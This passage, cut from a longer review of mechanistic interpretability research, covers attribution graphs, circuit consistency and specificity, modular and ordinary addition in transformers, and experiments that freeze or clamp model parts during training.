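predicted output(l) = D(1→l) f(1) + D(2→l) f(2) + … + D(l→l) f(l)

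Training adjusts the matrices W and D to make the predictions accurate while keeping most features at zero. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7 per cent.

Errors like this add up over the layers. In a smaller 18-layer model, the top next-token prediction of a replacement model with 10 million features matched the original's on only half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt, adding the transcoder's error back at every layer and token and fixing the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the original model's values. The local model then reproduces the original output exactly, but these corrections guarantee the match, so it is not evidence that the two models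 compute the output in the same way.

With these quantities fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions. The edge from a source feature to a target feature equals the source's activation times a fixed weight, so a source with activation 2 and weight 1.5 contributes 3. An attribution graph shows these edges from the prompt's tokens through the features to the output. The error terms appear as nodes that feed into later features but have no inputs of their own, so a path traced back to one stops there. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and lowers the explained share of the behaviour by 20 per cent. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

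Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph for this prompt contains a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, then to features that promote "Austin". It also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin".

### Checking a graph against the model

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which a pure shortcut from Dallas to Austin would not explain.

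Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic, because the procedure holds activations at chosen values over a range of layers, so direct effects inside that range have to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed whole groups of features, used the layer range with the largest effect and checked only the direction of the result, so their tests are much coarser than the graph's predictions.

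They also ran broader checks. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. One layer after a change, the local replacement model and the original model responded in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work.

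Many failures of attribution graphs come from holding the attention patterns fixed. When a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. When Haiku is asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers "B", and the graph traces this to a feature that is active just after the "B" in the prompt. The graph doesn't show how the model selected that option. Attribution graphs have finer units than the older maps, but they show less about this step, which Lieberum and colleagues had studied in Chinchilla by examining individual heads.

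### Consistency and specificity

A circuit map, whether drawn from one prompt or averaged over many, is more useful if it holds for other examples of the same task and differs from the maps of other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, May 2026) tested both properties in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included indirect object identification, addition and school science questions.

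For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored all heads and MLPs with EAP-IG and kept the top 10 per cent as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the heads and MLPs kept for at least half of the examples. It covered a median of 88.6 per cent of a single example's circuit. When they repeated the procedure with individual MLP neurons instead, the figure fell to 3.9 per cent.

To measure specificity, they ablated each task's circuit and compared the drop in that task's accuracy with the average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits. For circuits of heads and MLPs, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points, so these circuits were not specific, although they were consistent. The difference for neuron circuits was 29.4 points, which made them specific despite their inconsistency.

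A second attribution method gave the same contrast but different circuits. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts in either circuit). EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

The choice of units partly explains the lack of specificity. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLPs, so the top 10 per cent comes to about 23 parts. In the two Gemma models, more than 93 per cent of the parts in EAP-IG circuits were MLPs. Two circuits that each contain most of the same 26 MLPs are almost certain to overlap, and this overlap is little evidence about maps that cover only attention heads, like the one Wang and colleagues drew. But even ablating the parts that belonged to only one of two circuits usually hurt other tasks about as much as their own. Addition was the exception, losing 95 per cent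 of its accuracy while the other tasks lost 25 per cent.

Features may not solve the problem. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani found that circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders, which are related to transcoders, were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent. Similarly, Ameisen and colleagues had written twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found that no single feature was active on all twelve.

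### Many circuits for one mechanism

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested whether two different circuits mean that a model works in two different ways. They used a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In each sequence, five random words come before a target word, ten other words follow, and then the first five return and the model has to supply the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common in the training data, and added a mixed control condition.

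For each model and condition, the researchers extracted three circuits from separate samples, 75 in all. They used ACDC, an algorithm that tests connections one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the same word-frequency band had an overlap of 0.385, compared with 0.366 for circuits from different bands. This gap is small but statistically reliable, and it appeared in every model, so the circuits seem slightly specialised by word frequency.

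The circuits behave similarly even where their connections differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one band. This raised accuracy on the other bands by 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on that band. In the four larger models, the connections shared by at least three conditions gave nearly all of a full circuit's accuracy. Circuits from repeated samples of one band also worked equally well on each other's data, although in Pythia-1.4B only 21 to 27 per cent of their connections appeared in all three circuits.

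A test that can't detect specialisation would have given the same result, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also tried their procedure on small transformers trained on a task with two rules that demonstrably used different parts of the model. It detected the difference. Their conclusion covers only connections between whole heads and MLPs, so specialisation by token position, or among features inside a head or MLP, could still exist.

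Franco and colleagues (2026) traced indirect object circuits prompt by prompt and found systematic differences between sentence templates. A name mover could keep its general role across templates while carrying quite different signals. Wang and colleagues averaged over 15 templates, so their average may blend several of these variants.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also show that a common way of running a circuit alone overstates its accuracy. Researchers often keep every outgoing connection of a selected part, including those the search rejected. This raised the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected ones. Wang and colleagues also kept whole heads, so their 87 per cent supports the list of heads more than the particular connections between them. The main evidence for those connections is path patching.

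The gradient shortcut loses accuracy here too. At the same circuit size, EAP-IG circuits kept 2 to 15 per cent of the accuracy of the four larger models, while ACDC circuits kept 79 to 99 per cent. But extracting circuits with ACDC took about 736 GPU-hours, for models no larger than 1.4 billion parameters.

### The same task with two heads

GPT-2 small learned to identify indirect objects as a by-product of predicting web text. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models only on this task. Each input is a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and an end marker. After "John Mary John", the model must answer "Mary". With six names, there are 60 possible sequences. The models have no MLPs or normalisation, and their residual stream has eight dimensions.

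A single layer with one head fails. It gives each of the two names a probability of about one half, because the head attends to them almost equally and promotes both. A single layer with two heads, and the same total number of weights, gets every sequence right. The output of the first head points roughly towards the sum of the two names' vectors, and that of the second towards the right name minus the wrong one. Adding them cancels the wrong name:

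(right + wrong) + (right − wrong) = 2 × right

The match is approximate, since the second head's output also has a component along the sum.

Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, whose solution is closer to GPT-2's. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's query cut accuracy by about 100 per cent, and removing it from the value cut it by about 93 per cent. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads likewise act on the name movers through their queries.

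These models show that the logic of the task doesn't require 26 heads or several layers, but not that GPT-2 contains the two-head solution or that most of its 26 heads are superfluous. Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so the perfect score was on sequences the models had already seen. The names were also always in the same positions, whereas GPT-2 has to find them in sentences of varying length and wording, using heads that also serve other purposes. Adhikari plausibly suggests that learning many tasks at once makes the circuits of pretrained models more complex, but every model in the experiment learned only one task, so the results can't separate the effect of other tasks from that of varied sentences, a larger vocabulary or MLPs.

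## Addition: an exact account in a small transformer, tested against language models

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and described its computation from the embedding to the logits. Their account includes the MLP, which Wang and colleagues left unexplained in GPT-2 small and which Adhikari's tiny models don't have. Other researchers have since looked for the same algorithm in pretrained models and found parts of it.

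Adding modulo 113 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The model receives the two numbers followed by an equals sign, and gives its answer at the equals sign. It has four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and no layer normalisation. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

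The model soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until around 10,000 passes through the training data, after which it rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking.

### Numbers as angles

The model places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. For a frequency k, it represents the number a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. Adding 1 to a number moves it k places around a circle of 113 places.

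Adding two numbers now means adding two angles, which the model does with the standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The attention heads and the MLP compute these products. The last step compares the result with every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the output weights can store, so this step needs only a matrix multiplication. The result reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

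A modulus of 5 is small enough to work by hand. At frequency 1 each step is 72 degrees, so 3 sits at 216 degrees and 4 at 288. The cosine of the sum is (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81, and its sine is (−0.59 × 0.31) + (−0.81 × −0.95) = 0.59. These are the coordinates of 144 degrees, which is the position of 2, and 3 + 4 is indeed 2 modulo 5. Comparing this position with each candidate, and doing the same at frequency 2, gives these logits:

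| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.50 | −0.50 | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Both frequencies give the right answer the highest score but have different runners-up, so adding their scores widens the lead from 0.69 to 2.5. Adding frequencies matters much more with a modulus of 113, because the right answer leads the next best by only 0.0015 at any single frequency. The trained model uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The candidate that is 8 more than the right answer scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35.

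### Removing frequencies instead of heads

A Fourier transform rewrites a function of a and b as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues applied one to the model's logits for all pairs of numbers, which let them set chosen waves to zero without changing the others. The loss rose considerably when they removed any one of the five key frequencies, but not when they removed any other frequency.

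They also tested the MLP. For 433 of its 512 neurons, a formula built from sines and cosines at a single frequency, including their products, explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in the neuron's activation. The weights from the neurons to the logits use almost only ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. The loss below is the average negative log-probability of the right answer, and guessing evenly among 113 numbers would give 4.73:

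| Change to the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |

All but the last of these losses are so close to zero that their differences hardly matter in practice. The model works perfectly with the ten directions alone and does worse than guessing without them. No pair of tests on the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small gave such clear results.

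### Following the algorithm through training

The same ablations show when the model learned the algorithm. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the logits. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when only those frequencies are removed. Memorised answers should be spread over many frequencies, so removing the five key frequencies should hardly affect them, but it should make answers computed from angles much worse.

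Nanda and colleagues divide training into three phases:

- **Memorisation (up to 1,400 passes).** Training loss and excluded loss fall together. Restricted loss stays high, so the model isn't yet using the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400).** Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stay flat.
- **Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000).** Restricted loss keeps falling, test loss drops suddenly and the weights shrink sharply.

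The model had therefore built most of the algorithm well before its test accuracy improved. The memorised solution delayed the improvement because it still interfered on new pairs. Training included weight decay, which steadily pushes weights to be smaller, and the angle-based solution needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, the models didn't grok.

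Researchers can compute these measures only after training has finished, because the key frequencies are not known until then. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will happen.

### The Clock and the Pizza

The identities require the model to multiply a term in a by a term in b, and a ReLU neuron doesn't multiply. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked what happens when attention can't help with the multiplication. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention weights fixed to be uniform throughout training. Fixing the weights ablates everything attention does except mixing the inputs evenly.

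They call the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues the Clock, and propose another for the uniform models, the Pizza. It begins by averaging the two points on the circle, which gives

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The direction of this average encodes half the sum. To double the angle, the MLP can use the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. (At 30 degrees it gives 0.37 instead of 0.50.) Absolute values are easy for ReLU neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The two algorithms then produce different logits:

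Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

In the modulus-5 example, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 both equal 2, and the Clock gives that answer a logit of 1 in both cases. The Pizza at frequency 1 gives it 0.81 for 3 + 4 but only 0.31 for 0 + 2, because 0 and 2 are further apart on the circle and their average lies closer to the centre. At frequency 2 the two values swap, so a model that uses both frequencies can compensate for the low logit at each one.

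Zhong and colleagues isolated three circles in a uniform-attention model. The Pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variance in its logits, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The model got 32.8 per cent of sums right with a single circle and 91.4 per cent with all three. As they increased the proportion of ordinary to uniform attention, models switched from the Pizza pattern to the Clock pattern at a fairly sharp boundary, and wider models switched at a higher proportion. Many models fitted neither description. By a strict criterion, 34 per cent of the one-layer models had circular embeddings, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of models with two to four layers.

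Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the split between Clock and Pizza. They downloaded trained Clock and Pizza models that Zhong's group had released and examined the inputs to all the neurons that share a frequency. In both models, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the points filled the disc that averaging two points on a circle produces. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in these networks. An earlier paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), also argued that different architectures learn a single algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

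Zhong and colleagues mainly compared logits and gradients, which do differ between the models, whereas the disc appears earlier, at the input to the MLP. The later result therefore weakens the claim that the models use separate algorithms, but the measured difference in their outputs remains. Most of the evidence from the Fourier ablations also still holds. Those tests establish which frequencies the model uses and that it computes the sum's angle, and several ways of multiplying would be consistent with their results.

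A description can also look wrong because the researcher chose the wrong waves. Networks that learn to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use all frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they use only a few frequencies after a change of basis that replaces each nonzero number with an exponent. Modulo 5, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 2, with 1, 2, 4 and 3 equal to 2⁰, 2¹, 2² and 2³. Multiplying 3 by 4 then means adding their exponents, 3 and 2, modulo 4. The sum is 1, so the answer is 2¹, or 2. These networks also add on a circle, but they add the exponents instead of the numbers themselves.

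### Why particular frequencies survive

The transformer uses only five of 56 possible frequencies, and nothing in the task favours frequency 14 over 15. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the choice to the random starting weights. The paper studies fully connected networks, which are simpler than transformers, with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and a modulus of 23.

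At the start of training, each neuron's weights contain a little of every frequency. Each frequency has a magnitude and two phases, φ in the weights that read the inputs and ψ in the weights that write the output. He et al. prove that, within each neuron, the frequency with the largest initial magnitude and the smallest mismatch between ψ and 2φ grows exponentially faster than the rest. By the end of training, the neuron's weights contain only that frequency.

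The reason for the 2 is easiest to see with a squaring function in place of ReLU, as in their proofs. A neuron that receives cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) and squares it outputs

2 cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [1 + cos(w(a + b) + 2φ)]

Squaring produces the angle of the sum, but shifted by 2φ. The logit peaks at the right answer only if the output weight has the same shift, cos(wc + 2φ), which cancels it. Other terms that depend on φ remain, but they cancel when the network adds up the neurons sharing a frequency, provided their phases are evenly spread. He and colleagues observed nearly evenly spread phases in their trained networks. Even after these terms cancel, the squared version with equal weight on every frequency has peaks at 2a and 2b that are half as high as the one at the right answer, and these are wrong unless a and b are equal.

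This explains well why each neuron ends up with a single frequency and why that frequency varies with the random initialization. But it doesn't explain why Nanda and colleagues' transformer used only five frequencies, since the neurons in He and colleagues' networks covered all 11 available for a modulus of 23.

### Waves in ordinary addition

Most addition in language models' training data is ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap round. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) nevertheless found waves in GPT-2 XL after fine-tuning it on sums of numbers up to 260. For 15 + 93, a wave with period 2 raises the logits of all even numbers, and one with period 10 raises those of numbers ending in 8. Waves with long periods raise the logits of all numbers near 108. These waves single out 108 only in combination.

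To test this, Zhou and colleagues filtered waves out of the outputs of attention and MLP layers, dividing them at a period of about ten. The unfiltered model got 99.7 per cent of test sums right. These are the percentages after filtering:

| Filtered layers | Long periods removed | Short periods removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1 | 78.4 |
| MLP | 35.9 | 98.1 |
| Both | 5.9 | 27.1 |

The errors fit the explanation. Without long periods in the MLPs, answers were typically wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but kept the right last digit. Without short periods in attention, they were wrong by less than 6.

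They then trained the same architecture from random weights on the same sums. It reached only 94.4 per cent, its wrong answers were often off by one, and it showed no sign of the short-period waves. GPT-2 small trained from scratch reached 54 per cent. It reached 100 per cent with all five random seeds when it was given the pretrained model's number embeddings, which were held fixed while everything else started from random weights. The pretrained embeddings contain strong waves with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, but they also differ from random embeddings in other ways, so this result doesn't prove that the waves made the difference.

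A model trained from scratch on modular addition learns the circles, but these models, trained from scratch on ordinary addition, did not. One plausible reason is that approximate answers are easier to learn when numbers have magnitudes. Modulo 113, 112 isn't meaningfully larger than 0, so a rough sense of magnitude doesn't help. The experiments can't confirm this explanation because they also differ in model size and training procedure.

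### A helix in three language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers from 0 to 99 without fine-tuning. They describe the residual stream at a number *a* as a matrix times nine values: *a* itself, plus a sine and a cosine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The value *a* gives a line and each sine-cosine pair gives a circle, so the representation is a helix with four circles instead of the usual one.

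They tested the description by activation patching, but patched in the activation the helix predicts instead of the real one. In GPT-J, patching in the whole real activation raised the right answer's logit by 8.34 at the best layer. The helix raised it by 7.21, or 86 per cent as much. The nine directions that best capture the activations' variation raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with as many terms raised it by only 3.09. The helix did worse than those nine directions on three other tasks, including division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, so it doesn't capture everything these models represent about numbers.

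In GPT-J, a small set of attention heads copies the helices for a and b to the end of the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into logits. Patching 20 of the model's 448 heads gave 84 per cent of the effect of patching all of them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the Clock algorithm. Their evidence supports the algorithm's circular inputs and circular sum, but they acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the trigonometric step between them. A Pizza-like computation would begin and end with much the same representations. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models.

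GPT-J also differs from the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL in that its MLPs build the sum at all periods, whereas in GPT-2 XL the attention layers were the main source of the short-period waves.

### An algorithm or a bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as well as two sizes of Llama 3, and reached a different conclusion. They too found that a few heads move information to the end of the prompt and that MLPs produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, this circuit had a faithfulness of 0.96 across the four basic operations, and about 200 neurons per layer were enough for the middle and late MLPs to work.

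Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the prompt and found simple patterns. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by some number. An automatic procedure assigned 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one such rule. They argue that the model adds by combining many such rules, each of which slightly raises the logit of the right answer.

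Zeroing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on prompts to which the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. It lowered accuracy on other prompts by less. Zeroing the neurons for several rules that apply to a given prompt did far more damage than zeroing the same number of neurons from rules that don't. Zero ablation can exaggerate damage, but this comparison partly controls for that.

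They also followed Pythia-6.9B through training and saw the rules accumulate gradually. They saw no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism, the way the angles replaced memorisation in the small transformer. But their earliest checkpoint was 23,000 steps into training, so they could have missed an earlier phase.

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a wave with period 10, and a neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be part of a long-period wave. Nikankin and colleagues accept the Fourier features but think they are part of a larger mechanism. Whether the neurons together form one algorithm depends on how systematically they cover the possible sums, and the models' mistakes suggest that the coverage is uneven.

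Claude 3.5 Haiku shows a similar mixture. Lindsey and colleagues' attribution graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths. One adds rough sizes, combining something near 36 with something near 60 to get something near 92. The other adds the last digits, using a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" that leads to "ends in 5". Together they give 95. The two paths resemble the long and short periods in GPT-2 XL, but the features for pairs of digits work like entries in a memorised table, and the graph contains no rotation. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described carrying the one, which doesn't match the graph.

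The digit-pair feature is also active outside arithmetic prompts. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps predict the year of publication, which is the volume number plus 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

### Months that don't wrap round

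Questions about months are closer to the small transformer's task because they do involve modular addition. Six months after August is February, or 6 + 8 = 2 modulo 12. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B first computes 14 and then converts it into February. Earlier work had found that language models represent months and weekdays on circles, which suggested that they might add along those circles instead.

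They used gradient descent to find small subspaces of the residual stream that carry the month, the number of months to add and the answer. When they patched the input month or the number at points up to just before the MLP in layer 18, the model gave the matching new answer more than 95 per cent of the time. Immediately after that MLP, the success rate for changing the input month fell by about 80 percentage points, but they could now patch the answer directly. The same shift occurred at layer 18 for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

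Next they patched the answer from a question about months into a plain sum. In over 60 per cent of cases, this gave the full sum, such as 14 for "six months after August", or occasionally 100 more than that. It never gave a month. If the model had added modulo 12, the patch in this example should have carried only "February" or 2. The patches also distinguished 9 from 21, although both lead to September. For months questions that Llama gets wrong, such as twenty months after October, patching still gave the correct sum, here 30, in 63 per cent of cases, so the error often occurs when the model converts the sum to a month.

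The illusion Makelov and colleagues described is less of a worry here because Feucht and colleagues found each task's subspaces separately and did not optimise them to carry a sum from one task to another.

Probes that read the waves in ordinary sums could also steer the answers about months, weekdays and hours, but only when the researchers made the waves ten times their normal size. In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of that MLP, compute these waves for all four tasks. They fall into separate groups, each handling one period. Within a group, the neurons add two numbers on a circle of fixed size, which resembles what the small transformer learned. However, the periods are those of decimal arithmetic, such as 2, 5 and 10, and don't include 12 or 7, even when the question is about months or weekdays. Llama 3.1 8B also does surprisingly badly when asked directly for sums modulo 7,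 12 or 24.

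## Freezing or fixing parts of a transformer while it trains

Zhong and colleagues held attention uniform throughout training, and their models still learned to add modulo 59. Ablating part of a model during training tests whether the model needs that part to learn a skill, while ablating it after training tests whether the finished model relies on it.

A finished model may depend on a head even though another head would have learned the same job if the first had been missing during training. A part can also make learning much faster without being essential to the result.

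### Freezing attention or the MLPs

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained small Llama-style transformers in which some weights kept their random starting values. An attention head normally learns two matrices, W_Q and W_K, which turn the tokens' vectors h into queries and keys:

attention weights = softmax(QᵀK / √n), where Q = W_Q h and K = W_K h

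Here n is the size of the head's queries and keys. Besides a standard model, they trained three variants:

- **Frozen queries and keys:** W_Q and W_K stay random, and everything else learns.
- **Frozen MLPs:** the MLP weights stay random, and everything else learns.
- **Random mix:** a fixed random matrix replaces the attention weights, so every input gets the same mixture of positions. The value weights, MLPs and embeddings still learn.

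Freezing W_Q and W_K doesn't freeze the attention pattern, because the token vectors h can still change. Suppose a frozen head scores two tokens by multiplying the first entries of their vectors. If training moves both entries from 0.1 to 3, the score rises from 0.01 to 9 and the head attends strongly, even though its query and key weights haven't changed. The random mix rules this out because it doesn't depend on h.

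One of the test tasks, k-hop, chains several induction steps. In the sequence "a d c a d a", the last token is "a". The previous "a" is followed by "d", and the "d" before that one is followed by "c", so the two-hop answer is "c". The sequences had 100 tokens and required up to 16 hops. In a simpler retrieval task, the input contained up to 30 key-value pairs and the model had to return the value for one key.

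| | Standard | Frozen MLPs | Frozen queries and keys | Random mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-hop accuracy | 99.99% | 99.89% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Retrieval accuracy | 100% | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| Log perplexity, FineWeb-Edu | 3.05 | not reported | 3.16 | 4.08 |
| Log perplexity, Wikitext-103 | 2.78 | not reported | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Random pairs memorised | 100% | 19% | 69% | 67% |
| Trainable parameters in the memory test | 790,400 | 394,880 | 724,352 | 724,736 |
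| Bits stored per trainable parameter | 2.98 | 1.13 | 2.25 | 2.18 |

The model with frozen queries and keys does nearly as well as the standard one on k-hop and retrieval. Dong and colleagues found an ordinary two-layer induction circuit in its attention on the retrieval task, so a model can build induction heads without training its query and key weights. But it seems to need attention that depends on the input, since the random mix fails at both tasks. This comparison is imperfect because the random mix also had to use a different position encoding.

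Log perplexity is the average next-token loss, so lower is better. On FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, the three values correspond to perplexities of about 21, 24 and 59 if the logarithms are natural. Freezing queries and keys raises perplexity only slightly on FineWeb-Edu, but by about a third on Wikipedia text.

The memory test used 512² random pairs. Each value is one of 512 numbers and so takes 9 bits, which makes about 2.36 million bits in all. Multiplying this by the accuracy and dividing by the number of trainable parameters gives the bits per parameter. (One passage of the paper swaps the figures for the two frozen models, but this calculation confirms the ones in the table.)

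Freezing the MLPs halves the number of trainable parameters, so the model should store less, but it also stores less per trainable parameter. Freezing queries and keys removes only 8 per cent of the trainable parameters, yet the model memorises 31 per cent fewer pairs. Dong and colleagues conclude that MLPs do most of the memorising but work together with attention. The standard model memorised everything, so its 2.98 is a lower bound and the true gap may be larger. Slower learning may also explain some of the gap, since all models trained for 10,000 steps. In a separate test with larger models, the standard model, the model with frozen queries and keys, and the random mix all reached 100 per cent.

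The random mix also matched the standard model on addition modulo 599 and slightly beat it on sums of ten-digit numbers. In a sum, the relevant digits are always in the same positions, so a fixed mix can deliver them to the MLPs, whereas in k-hop the relevant positions depend on the sequence.

A frozen part remains in the model, and its weights can be useful even if they are random. The results for frozen queries and keys show that a model can work when those weights are left untrained, but they don't show that it can work when the weights are removed.

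### Eight heads where one would do

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, ablated the same heads after training and during it. They used two-layer transformers with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. Each input shows two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then repeats one, and the model has to give that character's label. For "A 0 B 1 A", the answer is 0. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so the model has to read them from the context.

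All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest from the finished model lowered accuracy by about 1 per cent, and removing any other single head had almost no effect. When Singh and colleagues instead removed all seven of the others, the model still got 98 per cent right, so either the strongest head or the other seven together are enough for nearly full accuracy.

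Next they trained the model eight times from the same starting weights, each time with a different second-layer head active and the other seven switched off throughout. Every head learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the full model. One of these heads had reached only 75 per cent when it was the only one kept in the finished eight-head model. That figure reflects how much of the task the head took on while training with the others, and greatly understates what it could learn.

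The extra heads therefore speed up learning but aren't necessary for it. Training with the strongest head and any one of the others gave a learning curve close to the full model's. But these models are tiny, and induction heads may play a different role in larger ones.

### Clamping one step at a time

The full model's loss first stalls at the level of guessing between the two labels in the context, then drops suddenly as the induction heads form. To find which parts of the circuit cause this pattern, Singh and colleagues developed a method they call clamping, which holds chosen activations at prescribed values throughout training while the remaining weights learn as usual. Clamping can switch a part off, as in the single-head runs, or supply a perfect version of one step, so that the learning curve shows how the model learns the remaining steps.

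They worked with the strongest second-layer head and supplied different steps in turn:

1. **Attention to the previous token.** They made a first-layer head attend only to the token before. The loss still stalled and then dropped, much as before.
2. **Everything the first layer contributes to matching.** For "A 0 B 1 A", the second layer computed its attention from "A A 0 B A", where each label's position holds the character that came before it. It then applied this attention to the original sequence. The sudden drop remained but took little more than a third as long.
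3. **The whole matching operation.** They fixed the head's attention on the right label, so the model only had to learn to copy it. The loss now fell smoothly from the start.
4. **Copying.** They used the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as the output logits. The loss stalled briefly and then dropped, so learning to match must involve more than one component.
5. **The first layer and copying together.** Only the matching inside the second layer was left to learn, and the loss fell much more smoothly.

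They identified three subcircuits from these curves. The first attends to the previous token and copies it forward, the second matches the query to the right key in the induction head, and the third copies the label to the output. Earlier work focused on the first two and often assumed that copying the label was easy.

A toy model shows why three smoothly learned parts can produce a sudden drop. In its simplest form, three numbers a, b and c have to multiply to 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent then raises a at the rate

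(1 − abc) × bc

If all three start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01, because a has little effect while b and c are small. With c clamped at 1, the rate is about 0.1. With both b and c clamped at 1, it is 0.9, and a closes the remaining gap exponentially with no initial stall. When nothing is clamped, all three grow slowly until they are large enough to speed one another up.

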